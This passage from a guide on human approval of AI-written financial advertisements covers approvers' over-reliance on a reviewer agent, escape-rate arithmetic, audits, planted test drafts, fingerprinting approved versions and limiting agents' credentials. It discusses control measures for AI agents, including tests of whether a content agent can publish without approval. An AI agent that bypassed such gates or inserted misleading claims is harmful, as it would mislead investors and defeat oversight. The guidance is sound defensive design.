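The same thing could easily happen in a firm. A compliance director who would never let an agent with a 74% detection rate publish advertisements alone might approve the same agent because "a principal signs off on everything". If the principal catches 5% of what the agent misses, the principal's review raises the detection rate from 74% to about 75%.

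The best reply is that an approver can check things that many of the overseers Green describes can't. A principal who sees the claim "has paid 6% every year" can open the payment history, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. People with AI also do better on average than people without it, so bad oversight in some settings doesn't justify removing people from all of them.

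That reply works well for claims that can be checked against a record, but less well for the overall impression, which no record contains. It also doesn't address Green's point about false reassurance. Green would require institutions to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. A firm can apply the same principle by setting its reviewer agent's cut-off as if no person would read the drafts it passes, and relaxing the cut-off only once it has its own data on what the approver catches.

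### Design choices with some experimental support

Asking approvers to judge a draft before they see the agent's verdict has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It also preserves independent opinions, which are valuable when people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which combined human and AI judgements were more accurate than either alone because their mistakes differed. But the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also judged first, and they still abandoned 38 correct answers. The software should therefore save the first judgement. If the approver objects to a claim and then drops the objection after seeing that the agent passed it, a second person should review the claim.

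The evidence for each claim should appear beside it, because people check less when checking takes effort. For the "6%" claim, the approver should see the whole payment history, not just the three good years. The agent's written explanation is a poor substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025). They found that explanations were associated with better results when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't. This is also a correlation, and only 24 of the 370 comparisons had both explanations and feedback.

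Caruso and colleagues found that constant confirmation makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, so feedback to approvers needs some care. A tick after every correct approval would mostly remind them that violations are rare. A monthly session on the violations that they or the agent missed would teach them where the agent is weak. Nobody seems to have tested such sessions on compliance staff, but they need few resources.

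The decline in Anthropic's experiment indirectly supports a cap on daily volume. No study here shows where the cap should be, so a firm has to start from reading time. If a principal has five hours a day for review and a typical advertisement takes 15 minutes, the cap is 20. When 60 arrive, the firm needs more principals or fewer drafts, because otherwise each advertisement gets five minutes. Forcing people to wait before answering is no substitute. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists a forced delay among the remedies that failed to eliminate the rare-target effect.

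The evidence for a second reader is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. A second reader probably adds most by working separately. If the first reader catches 70% of violations and the second independently catches 70% of the rest, together they catch 91%. If the second sees the first one's approval and catches only 20% of the rest, they catch 76%. For a high-risk item, such as a new drug claim, the second reader should start from a clean copy.

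An approver who knows how a fund works will notice more than one who knows only the rulebook. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, people improved on the AI when they were better than it at the task. But experts are still prone to automation bias, and in Caruso and colleagues' analysis they were no better protected than others against the rare-target effect, so a firm can't raise the daily cap just because its approvers are experienced.

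### Design choices that rest on practice alone

Requiring a reason for each approval is sensible, but the experiments above didn't test it. Approvers may paste "reviewed, compliant" every time or let the agent write the reason. A narrower question is harder to answer without reading the draft, so the form could ask for the weakest claim and the page of the record that supports it. Laboratory evidence for this approach is mixed. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the rare-target effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect came back when other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked was really a target.

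The case for keeping approvers independent of sales targets also rests on practice and common sense. Suppose a bonus tied to the campaign makes each rejection feel five times as bad to the approver. The chance of non-compliance at which they would stop a draft then rises from the earlier threshold of about 5% to 20%, even if they are honest and read every word. Approvers should therefore report to someone outside marketing, and their pay shouldn't depend on how many drafts they release or how quickly.

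The approver also needs real power to refuse. The publishing system should hold a rejected draft, the head of marketing should not be able to release it, and any appeal should go to someone at least as qualified as the approver. Rejecting a draft should take no more clicks than approving it, and the paperwork should wait until the draft has been stopped. An approver who has to defend each refusal to an angry campaign manager will probably refuse less often, though this is a judgement from experience, not an experimental result.

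### Signs that the gate has become a formality

The clearest sign that an approver didn't read a piece is an approval time too short to read it. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 600-word web page takes around two and a half minutes, not counting time to check the evidence. If the software records an approval 20 seconds after the page first opened, the approver didn't read it then. They may have read an earlier draft, so the firm should ask before drawing conclusions. A long time proves much less, because the page may have stayed open during lunch. Whether the approver opened the payment history is a better sign of checking than the time recorded.

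An approver who agrees with the agent almost every time may still be checking the drafts properly. In the invented example, 1.2% of the drafts the agent passed were non-compliant, so a perfect approver would agree with the agent on 98.8% of them, and one who never read anything would agree on 100%. Because those rates are so close, the firm learns more from the drafts on which the agent was wrong. If the approver agreed with nearly all of those as well, the second check is adding almost nothing. It also helps to save the approver's first judgements before the agent's verdict appears, since they show whether the approver ever held a different view.

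Months without a rejection are more informative when an approver reviews many drafts. Suppose 2% of the drafts reaching an approver are non-compliant and the approver catches 70% of those. Each draft then has a 1.4% chance of a justified rejection. With 20 drafts a month, the chance of three months without a rejection is 43%. With 300 drafts a month, the chance of even one such month is only about 1.5%, so several in a row would be strong evidence that either the approver is missing violations or the drafts are cleaner than the firm assumed. Planted test items can help to tell which.

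A log with no rejections can also have an innocent explanation. Some approvers phone the writer and ask for a change before they record a decision, so only the approval is logged. The firm can check this by comparing the first version each approver saw with the one they released. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that the gate works either, because an approver may send back a third of all drafts over commas and brand colours and still approve false promises.

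## Measuring how many violations get through

The best public figures on the violations that human approvers miss come from the US brokerage industry. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, which proposes to relax prior approval, FINRA reports what its staff found in the retail communications that firms had to file from 2023 to 2025.

| Filings | Number | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |
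| Before first use, all | 4,501 | 24% |
| Before first use, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% (889) |
| Before first use, fund rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 13% (176) |

A principal generally had to approve each communication before the firm filed it. Principals therefore approved roughly 17,000 non-compliant communications, which reached the public before FINRA's staff read them. In 2025 the staff took an average of 15 business days to review such a filing, down from 38 in 2023.

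According to the notice's footnotes, FINRA counts a filing as non-compliant if it falls short of the rule in any way, so the figures don't distinguish technical errors from false promises. The filings also aren't a random sample of what brokers publish, because FINRA left out voluntary filings and established firms have to file only material about certain products. About 150,000 of the filings concerned investment funds, so the 10% figure mainly describes fund advertising.

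New firms account for most of the 24%. They must file everything they distribute widely, and they filed about four in five of the non-compliant pieces of material submitted before use. Without them the rate would be about 6%, lower than for material filed after use.

These figures are not enough to calculate the principals' detection rate, because nobody counted the non-compliant drafts that the principals stopped. If 10% of drafts broke the rules and the principals caught none, 10% of the approved material would be non-compliant. The share would also be about 10% if 36% of drafts broke the rules and the principals caught 80% of them.

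### Two reviewers in a row

In an invented example that includes all the numbers missing from FINRA's data, a firm's content agents write 10,000 drafts, of which 800 are non-compliant. The reviewer agent stops 90% of the non-compliant drafts (720) and wrongly stops 5% of the compliant ones (460). It passes the other 8,820 drafts to a human approver, and 80 of them (0.9%) are non-compliant.

An approver who catches 70% of the 80 violations lets 24 through. One who catches only 30%, because they defer to the agent or tend to miss the same problems it does, lets 56 through. At three minutes a draft, either approver needs 441 hours, or about 8 hours for each violation the stronger approver catches and 18 for each one the weaker approver catches. Three minutes might be enough for a short email, but at 15 minutes a draft the review would take 2,205 hours.

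For other numbers, let *N* be the number of drafts, *b* the share that are non-compliant, *a* the agent's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate. Let *h* be the share of the agent's misses that the person catches. Then:

- drafts that reach the person = *Nb*(1 − *a*) + *N*(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)
- violations among them = *Nb*(1 − *a*)
- violations published = *Nb*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If the person never rejects a compliant draft, the escape rate is 24 in 8,764 approved drafts (0.27%) for the stronger approver and 56 in 8,796 (0.64%) for the weaker one.

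The firm has to measure *h* on violations that the agent missed. Testing the agent and the person separately and multiplying their miss rates works only if the misses are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss a violation when the agent has missed it too. In that case, if the agent misses 10% of violations and the person, working alone, misses 30%, then 3% get through, or 24 of the 800.

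Suppose instead that 600 of the 800 violations are obvious and 200 are subtle. The agent catches every obvious one and misses 80 of the subtle ones. The person, working alone, misses 100 of the obvious ones and 140 of the subtle ones, which is still 30% overall. All 80 violations that reach the person are subtle, and the person misses 70% of subtle violations, so 56 get through. An approver who catches 70% of all violations can therefore catch only 30% of those the agent misses.

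*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the general formula in a study of doctors who read breast X-rays with a computer's help. The chance that the doctor and the computer both miss a case is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive when they tend to miss the same cases. In the example, the covariance is 0.04, so the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.07, or 56 in 800. If the approver is especially good at catching the implied claims that the agent misses, the covariance can be negative, and fewer than 24 violations would get through.

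The formula assumes that the machine's verdict doesn't sway the person's judgment. Since that may not hold, Strigini and colleagues propose a second model with separate human miss rates for the cases the machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A firm can estimate both rates by giving approvers test drafts along with the agent's real verdicts.

Even a weak correlation between two reviewers' misses can greatly increase the number of violations that get through. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how people and four AI models judged 999 images in a test of synthetic legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. A person therefore adds more to a model's review than another model would. But in the invented example, a correlation of 0.29 between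 the two reviewers' misses raises the number of escapes from 24 to 56.

Two reviewers whose false alarms are independent may still tend to miss the same violations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two programs that detect AI-written text on 1.77 million human-written pages. Both programs wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. On AI-written text, however, their misses were correlated, at 0.27 in one dataset and 0.18 in another. A firm can check whether its own reviewers' misses are correlated, but it has to test them on non-compliant drafts.

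### Re-reviewing approved items

A compliance team can't work out from the gate's own logs what share of violations get through. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a similar result for systems in which AI agents select items and an expert judges only the selection. In their example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers and experts accept 120 of those. The AI reviewers might have found all the acceptable papers or only 13% of them, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. Agreement between the agents doesn't help either, because they may all make the same mistake. A compliance team that checks only the drafts its agent flags likewise can't tell how many violations the agent missed.

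A gate can record no failures and still miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand and the automated gate that checks its conversations. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. It failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its developers had never connected those notes to the gate.

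If two reviewers read the same drafts separately, the firm can learn a little about how many violations both missed from the overlap in what they caught. Of the 800 obvious and subtle violations, only the agent would catch 184, only the person would catch 24, and both would catch 536. The standard estimate of the number missed, which biologists also use to count wild animals, is 184 × 24 ÷ 536, or about 8. Chang and Zhang show that the true number is at least this high when reviewers tend to find the same items. Here the true number is 56, so the estimate is a correct minimum but too low to be much use.

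The reliable method is to have independent experts re-review a random sample of approved items. Lawyers use the same idea, called an elusion test, when they search large collections of documents for a lawsuit. They reread a random sample of the documents that their search left out. The law firm Hunton describes a case in which a US court found such a test reasonable.

The experts who check the sample should be people who didn't approve any of the items, and they shouldn't know the earlier verdicts. ACEDS, an association of legal search specialists, warns of bias when reviewers know that every document in the sample received the same verdict. A firm can avoid this by mixing in some rejected drafts. It should also have two experts read each item. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations separately, and one found 15 defects and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements,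 one person had missed a real defect.

Approved drafts may contain violations even if a sample of them has none. If the escape rate is *e*, the chance of finding none in *n* items is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. For a clean sample of 300 items, the upper limit is 1%, or about 88 escapes among the roughly 8,800 approved drafts.

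An audit of that size barely distinguishes the two approvers. The experts would find no violations about 44% of the time with the stronger approver, who lets 24 through, and about 15% of the time with the weaker one, who lets 56 through. Even if the firm dropped human review and published all 80 violations the agent missed, the audit would find none of them 6 or 7% of the time.

With 3,000 items, the experts would expect about 8 violations for the stronger approver and 19 for the weaker one. If the firm treated 13 or more as a sign of weak review, it would misjudge either approver about 6 or 7% of the time. But at 15 minutes an item, the audit would take 750 hours, far more than the original review. The firm could spread it over ten months, as long as the reviewer agent, the approvers and the kinds of draft stayed much the same.

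The firm can save effort by sampling risky items more heavily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. A model gives each item a risk score, and the software draws high-scoring items more often. The software then gives less weight to items that were more likely to be drawn, which keeps the estimate unbiased. This method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling the same number of items by views alone.

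For example, suppose that 1,000 of the stronger approver's 8,764 approved items look risky and contain 16 of the 24 escapes. If the experts read 200 of these and 100 of the others, they should find about three violations, compared with fewer than one in a simple random sample of 300. Each violation found in the risky group counts as 5 in the estimate, and each one found in the other group counts as 78. A single find in the other group would therefore more than quadruple the estimate, so the firm shouldn't make that part of the sample too small.

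Pinterest also counts views instead of items. This would suit advertising, since a false promise that 20,000 people read does more harm than one on a page that nobody visits. The firm could report both figures, and list serious violations separately so that readers don't miss them among the technical slips.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which is cheap but risky when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They give a standard correction:

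true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the stronger approver, an AI auditor that detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant items would flag 1.2% of the approved drafts. From these figures, the formula would return the true escape rate, 0.27%. But if the firm believed the auditor's false alarm rate was 1.2%, the formula would return about 0.02%, or two escapes instead of 24. A firm would do better to use the model to choose which items to sample and have experts judge them.

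### Planting test items

Random audits need large samples because violations are rare. A firm can measure its approvers much faster by planting drafts with known faults among the real ones. With 20 planted drafts, the approver who catches 70% of violations would catch at least ten of them 98% of the time, while the one who catches 30% would do so only 5% of the time. Twenty planted drafts can distinguish the two approvers at least as well as an audit of 3,000 approved items.

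However, the result depends heavily on which faults the test team plants. In the example with obvious and subtle violations, the same approver catches 83% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, so a test with only obvious faults would make the approver look excellent. The team should run each test draft through the reviewer agent first and plant only the drafts that the agent passes. Past escapes are a good source of faults to imitate. Planted items can't show how often new kinds of violation get through, so the firm still needs the random audit.

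*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes how a Houston crime laboratory runs this kind of test. It disguises test cases as police evidence, with a target of 5% of each section's caseload. Analysts completed 901 test cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. Some had forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Analysts who correctly identify a test receive a gift card, and those who guess wrong pay $1. The laboratory also asks why they suspected a test, which helps it disguise the next one.

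The analysts handled all 901 cases satisfactorily. Either their work was excellent or the tests were too easy, so a firm with a perfect score should plant harder test items. The unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the tests. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to be pure cocaine, and the staff who made the sample had contaminated it. An approver might reject a planted advertisement for a real fault that the test team overlooked, so a second expert should check each item before the team plants it.

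Airport screening illustrates the risk of using test items that look artificial. Many X-ray machines insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and record how many the screeners find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these composite images from an airport where screeners found 88% of the inserted weapons. The 51 screeners rated 34% of the images as visibly flawed or unrealistic, such as one with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers warn that screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

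Approvers might recognise a planted test item by an unknown writer's name or a campaign code that doesn't exist. The best planted item is probably a real draft with one sentence changed and its usual details intact. Approvers should report any item they recognise as a test, and the firm should exclude it from the detection rate. If an approver recognises 6 of 20 planted items and catches 5 of the other 14, the detection rate is 36%. Counting the 6 as catches would raise it to 55%.

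Staff should know that the firm plants items, but not when. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy. Planting too many items could also inflate the measured catch rate, because people catch a larger share of violations when violations are common. Adding 44 planted items to the 8,820 drafts would raise the share of non-compliant drafts from 0.9% to 1.4%, but planting at Houston's 5% rate would raise it to 5.6%.

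The worst outcome is that an approver misses a planted fault and the firm publishes it. The Houston laboratory keeps a list of its test DNA profiles so that none of them enters the national database. A firm needs a similar list, hidden from approvers, and its publishing system must block anything on it. The firm should test this block with a harmless item before it plants a false claim. The block should also keep planted claims out of the approved-claims library, where a content agent could copy them into a real advertisement.

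### Setting the agent's cut-off

A firm that knows how many violations its approvers catch can decide how strict the reviewer agent should be. Suppose a wrong rejection does harm *R*, a wrong approval does 50 times as much, and the firm can choose between four cut-offs for the same 10,000 drafts.

| Cut-off | Non-compliant drafts the agent stops | Compliant drafts the agent stops | Total harm if the person catches 70% of the rest | Total harm if the person catches 30% of the rest |
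|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 2% | 2,584*R* | 5,784*R* |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 1,660*R* | 3,260*R* |
| Strict | 96% | 15% | 1,860*R* | 2,500*R* |
| Very strict | 99% | 40% | 3,800*R* | 3,960*R* |

The medium cut-off causes the least harm when approvers catch 70% of violations, and the strict cut-off does when they catch 30%. A firm that assumes a 70% catch rate when the real rate is 30% will choose the medium cut-off and cause 30% more harm than necessary.

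The firm can also compare two cut-offs without knowing the exact harm. Moving from the medium to the strict cut-off stops 48 more violations and wrongly stops 920 more compliant drafts. The weaker approver would have let 34 of those violations through, so the change is worthwhile if one wrong approval is worse than about 27 wrong rejections. The stronger approver would have let only 14 through, which raises that threshold to about 64. A stricter agent also leaves subtler violations for the person, who will probably catch a smaller share of them. The extra strictness then prevents less harm than the table shows, which favours a somewhat more lenient cut-off. For example, if the stronger approver caught only 50% of the remaining violations at the strict cut-off, the total harm there would be 2,180*R* instead of 1,860*R*.

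If the agent gives a reliable probability that a draft is non-compliant, the firm can instead use the earlier threshold, *R*/(*A* + *R*), but reduce *A*, the harm from a wrong approval, to allow for what the person catches. With the costs in the table, the new threshold, *R*/((1 − *h*)*A* + *R*), is about 6% for the stronger approver and 3% for the weaker one.

The calculation changes if a person reads only the drafts that the agent escalates. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If a review costs $25 and a wrong approval costs $5,000, the cut-off is 99.5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also subtracts the chance that an error remains after the review. If that chance is 0.3%, the cut-off falls to 99.2%, because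 a review that misses errors is worth less.

These formulas work badly when the agent's confidence scores are unreliable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested several models in a setting where a wrong automatic decision cost as much as ten human reviews. For one model with reliable scores, the formula's cut-off cost the equivalent of 0.25 reviews per item, close to the best possible result. For a second model with unreliable scores, it cost 0.99, about the same as having a person review every item. When a wrong decision cost as much as 100 reviews, the second model's cost rose to 3.04 per item. Adjusting its scores to match its real accuracy reduced that to 1.28, still more than the cost of reviewing everything.

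A firm can count mistakes at each cut-off, as in the table, instead of treating the scores as probabilities, but it then needs enough test cases. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) describes a cut-off chosen on 200 cases to keep errors at or below 10% of accepted decisions, but on new cases 14% of accepted decisions were wrong. The problem is worse for strict cut-offs because they leave few mistakes to count. In a test with 100 non-compliant drafts, the strict cut-off in the table would let through about four and the very strict one about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

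## Publishing only the approved version and keeping the record

An approval covers one version of a draft, but the public may see another. Suppose a principal has approved the fund company's corrected advertisement, which gives all five years' payments and then warns that investors may lose money. To save space, a web editor cuts the first sentence to "The fund paid 6% in three of the last five years." The remaining text is true, but it omits the two bad years.

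Software can do similar damage. A content agent that personalises the advertisement for younger readers might add "so you could start earning 6% today". A translation can turn "may lose money" into a milder phrase. Translating it back into English won't reliably expose the mistake, because a language model may restore the usual warning.

The layout can also change while the wording stays the same. On a phone, the page might fold the warning under "read more", much as the Lucemyra homepage kept the drug's risks behind a header. Gmail cuts off emails larger than about 102 kilobytes and puts the rest behind a link, so a warning at the bottom of a long email can be hidden.

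Finally, an advertisement can become non-compliant even if its wording stays the same. Once the fund makes its next annual payment, "three of the last five years" refers to a different five years and may be false.

### Releasing only the approved version

A firm can prevent most of these problems by taking five steps in order.

1. Freeze the version. The firm saves everything that determines what the reader sees, including pictures and layout files. Any later edit creates a new version.
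2. Compute its digital fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
3. Tie the approval to the fingerprint, along with the audience, channel and language that the approver had in mind.
4. Let the publishing system recompute the fingerprint just before release. It should publish only if the result matches a current approval for that audience and channel, and the item isn't a planted test.
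5. Set an expiry date, after which the approval no longer counts.

The frozen version has to include any shared files. Many websites load the standard warning from one file that hundreds of pages use. If someone edits that file, every page changes, but the fingerprint of each page's own text stays the same. The publishing system should also release the frozen copy itself. If it checks the fingerprint and then fetches the draft again, an edit made between the two steps will be published without approval. The system should check a scheduled email at the moment of sending, since the approval may expire while the email waits.

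A fingerprint identifies a file but can't show how a phone or an email program will display it. The approver should therefore see images of the finished piece at phone and desktop size, and the firm should send itself a test copy of each email.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the claims are still true. For the fund advertisement, it would be sensible for approval to expire the day before the next annual payment. To catch less predictable changes, the firm can fingerprint the evidence too. If the payment history or the prospectus changes, the system can then suspend every approval that relies on it. This works for a web page, but for an email campaign it can only stop messages that haven't been sent.

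### Changes that need fresh approval

Sending an advertisement back to a principal for every change of colour would add to the fatigue described earlier. FINRA's answers on filing offer one way to separate minor changes from material ones. A firm can redesign an advertisement for phones, move it from print to its website or change its colour scheme without refiling, provided the content hasn't materially changed. It can also substitute a fund's new name without refiling, or add the ten-year performance figures that SEC rules require once the fund is old enough.

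These answers concern filing and don't settle when a principal must approve something again. They are also a poor guide to layout changes, because a redesign for phones can hide a warning. Under another of FINRA's answers, a firm may link to further explanation, but a link can't correct a communication that is misleading on its face. Moving a warning behind a link should therefore count as a change of content.

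The following triggers would suit most firms.

| Change | What the gate should do |
|---|---|
| New wording in a claim or warning, or a new picture | Require fresh approval |
| A warning moves, shrinks or goes behind a link, or a claim becomes more prominent | Require fresh approval |
| New audience or channel | Require fresh approval |
| Translation | Require approval from someone who reads the language and knows the product |
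| New figures in an approved template | Check the figures against the records with code, and escalate if the words around them may no longer fit |
| New colours or screen size, with everything equally prominent | Let the reviewer agent compare images of both versions, and escalate any doubt |
| Change to the product, the evidence or the rules | Suspend the approval until someone rechecks the affected claims |

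The template row needs some care, because a correct value can still make an approved sentence false. If the template reads "the fund has raised its payment to [rate]%" and the fund paid 6% the year before, code could correctly insert 3% and the sentence would be false. A US brokerage firm should also ask its lawyers before it skips a principal's approval for any edit, since FINRA's answers don't define when an edit creates a new communication.

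Ten edits that each look trivial may together make a balanced advertisement one-sided, so the software should compare each new version with the last version a person approved in full, not with the one just before it.

### Separate credentials

These controls don't work if the content agent can publish by another route. Its account should allow it only to save drafts and read the evidence file, not to approve or publish content, edit the evidence, change the reviewer agent's cut-off or extend an expiry date. The reviewer agent's account should be able to record a verdict but not alter the draft. The human approver should use a personal login that no software shares.

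The easiest mistake to make is running the content agent under a marketing manager's login, which gives the agent all of her permissions. An email tool, or a browser already logged in to the company's social media account, can also let the agent publish without approval. A firm can test for this by instructing the agent to publish a harmless page without approval and checking that every attempt fails.

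FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on December 7, 2026, supports this kind of separation. According to Almazora, it suggests limits that would keep AI agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. His summary doesn't mention publishing systems, but an agent that can send an unapproved promise to 20,000 customers needs limits for much the same reason.

For an approval gate, the report's advice on shutdown authority means naming someone who can revoke the content agent's access at any hour without asking the marketing department. That person also needs a separate way to stop the publishing system, because emails already in the queue will still go out after the agent is stopped.

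### Text written anew for each reader

A firm can't fingerprint a chatbot's reply or an agent's email to one customer in advance, because the text doesn't exist until just before the customer reads it. The firm can instead approve the parts used to build the text, approve the system that writes it, or review some of it afterwards.

When a firm approves the parts, the agent may use only approved templates and permitted claims. FINRA accepts a version of this for filing. A firm that has filed a fact sheet needn't file later ones based on the same template if it has updated only statistics or other non-narrative information. This approach gives the firm the most control over each sentence, but nobody checks the combinations. A library of 20 approved sentences allows 4,845 different selections of four, ignoring order. Nobody checks whether a sentence suits the question, either. If a customer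 asks "Could I lose money?", a chatbot could mislead them by replying, accurately, that the fund made a payment in four of the last five years.

If the firm approves the system instead, a qualified person signs off a particular combination of model, instructions, documents and settings after testing it. The agent can then answer questions that no template covers, but nobody has approved its individual answers. Suppose the fund company's chatbot gets through 3,000 test conversations without a violation. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, its true violation rate could still be 0.1%. At 200,000 conversations a month, that would be 200 violations, and possibly more if customers ask stranger questions than the testers did. The approval must also lapse when any component changes. The firm can detect changes to its own instructions and documents by fingerprinting them, but for a hosted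 model it usually has only the version name that the provider reports.

Sampling conversations afterwards shows how the system behaves with real customers, including unusual ones. However, it can't prevent a violation the first time it occurs, and most conversations go unread. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a monthly sample of 1,000 conversations would contain one violation on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

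It is probably best to combine all three. The chatbot would use fixed, approved wording for anything about performance, risk or fees, and write the rest freely. A reviewer agent would check each complete reply before the customer sees it, which takes a few seconds and catches some bad combinations. People would then read a sample, weighted towards risky topics. Under the current brokerage rule, this suits replies that count as correspondence, but approving a system doesn't replace a principal's approval of a retail communication that needs it.

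The firm should save every reply as the customer received it, because running the same prompt again may produce a different answer. How long it must keep routine automatic messages is less settled. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA asks commenters what difficulties firms have in supervising and keeping factual messages that software generates without human involvement, such as balance summaries and price alerts.

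### The approval record

The approval record should show someone who wasn't there what the approver saw and why they approved it. The example record below, for the fund advertisement, uses invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and use | Web advertisement, public website, US retail investors, English |
| Text | "The fund paid 6% in three of the last five years, 3% in one and nothing in the other. Past performance does not guarantee future results, and you may lose money." |
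| Rendered layout | Images at phone and desktop size. All text is the same size, with no photograph |
| Fingerprint | 7c1e…b804, covering text, pictures and layout files |
| Prompts | Marketing's request to the content agent, and the standing instructions of both agents (version 14) |
| Model versions | Content agent: model A, October 3 release. Reviewer agent: model B, September 21 release, cut-off 0.90 |
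| Evidence file | Payment history for 2021 to 2025, page 2. Prospectus of May 1, 2026, page 12. Fingerprints of both, and a log showing that both agents opened them |
| Rule version | FINRA Rule 2210 and the firm's own requirements, as of November 16, 2026 |
| Agent's verdict | Pass, score 0.97. Both sentences match their sources, and the required warnings are present |
| Human's first judgement, before seeing the verdict | Compliant |
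| Human's decision and reason | Approved by M. Alvarez, principal. "The weakest claim is 'three of the last five years'. I checked it against page 2 of the payment history. The warning is as easy to read as the figures on a phone." |
| Times | Agent's verdict 10:42. Alvarez opened the draft at 11:05 and the payment history at 11:07, and approved at 11:16. First published 14:00 |
| Changes between versions | Version 1 claimed "6% every year" and "your capital is protected". The agent rejected it. Version 2 had the present text, with "6%" in very large type over a couple on a sailing boat. Alvarez rejected it. Version 3 has even type and no photograph |
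| Expiry | The day before the next annual payment, or at once if the evidence or the rules change |
| Last used | Blank until the firm takes the page down |

The record needs to include the images to show why Alvarez rejected version 2 and approved version 3, because the two versions have identical text. It also needs a copy of the evidence as it stood that day, because a link to the payment history will later show next year's figures.

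The system, not the content agent, should fill in the times, versions and fingerprints. The firm should also keep a copy of the fingerprints where the people who manage the records can't change them. Otherwise, someone could alter an old advertisement and replace its fingerprint to match.

### What regulators ask firms to keep

The brokerage rule requires much less than this. As Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 2210*, a guide from a company that sells archiving software, summarises it, a firm must keep:

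- a copy of the communication, with the dates of first and last use;
- the name of any principal who approved it, and the date;
- the name of the person who prepared or distributed it, if no principal approved it before use;
- the source of any statistical table, chart or similar illustration.

The October change on projected performance also requires firms to record the source of any projection or targeted return. FINRA added this requirement by amendment, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications*. None of these provisions requires firms to record the reason for an approval, a reviewer agent's verdict or the rejected versions, which are the entries most useful for finding out later why a bad claim was approved.

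SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokerage firms to keep communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule also requires them to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or with a complete audit trail that lets them recreate the original. Website editing software that saves only the latest version of a page meets neither condition. If FINRA requires a record but sets no retention period, firms must keep it for six years.

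Neither the SEC nor FINRA has written retention rules specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel assembled by the technology firm Red Oak believes existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. It is unclear whether those duties cover prompts. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical case in which a compliance officer has ChatGPT draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the responses, and FINRA then alleges a failure to keep records. The article says such cases are likely to happen regularly.

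FINRA's oversight reports suggest more than its rules require. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) was the first to include a separate section on generative AI. It says firms "may want to consider" storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check outputs regularly for errors. FINRA also suggests that firms consider how to monitor AI agents' access to systems and data, track their actions and decisions, and restrict what they do. It warns that an agent's many steps of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. The 2027 report repeats the concern about limited auditability and suggests detailed activity logs. A firm wouldn't break a rule just by ignoring these suggestions, but it might struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable.

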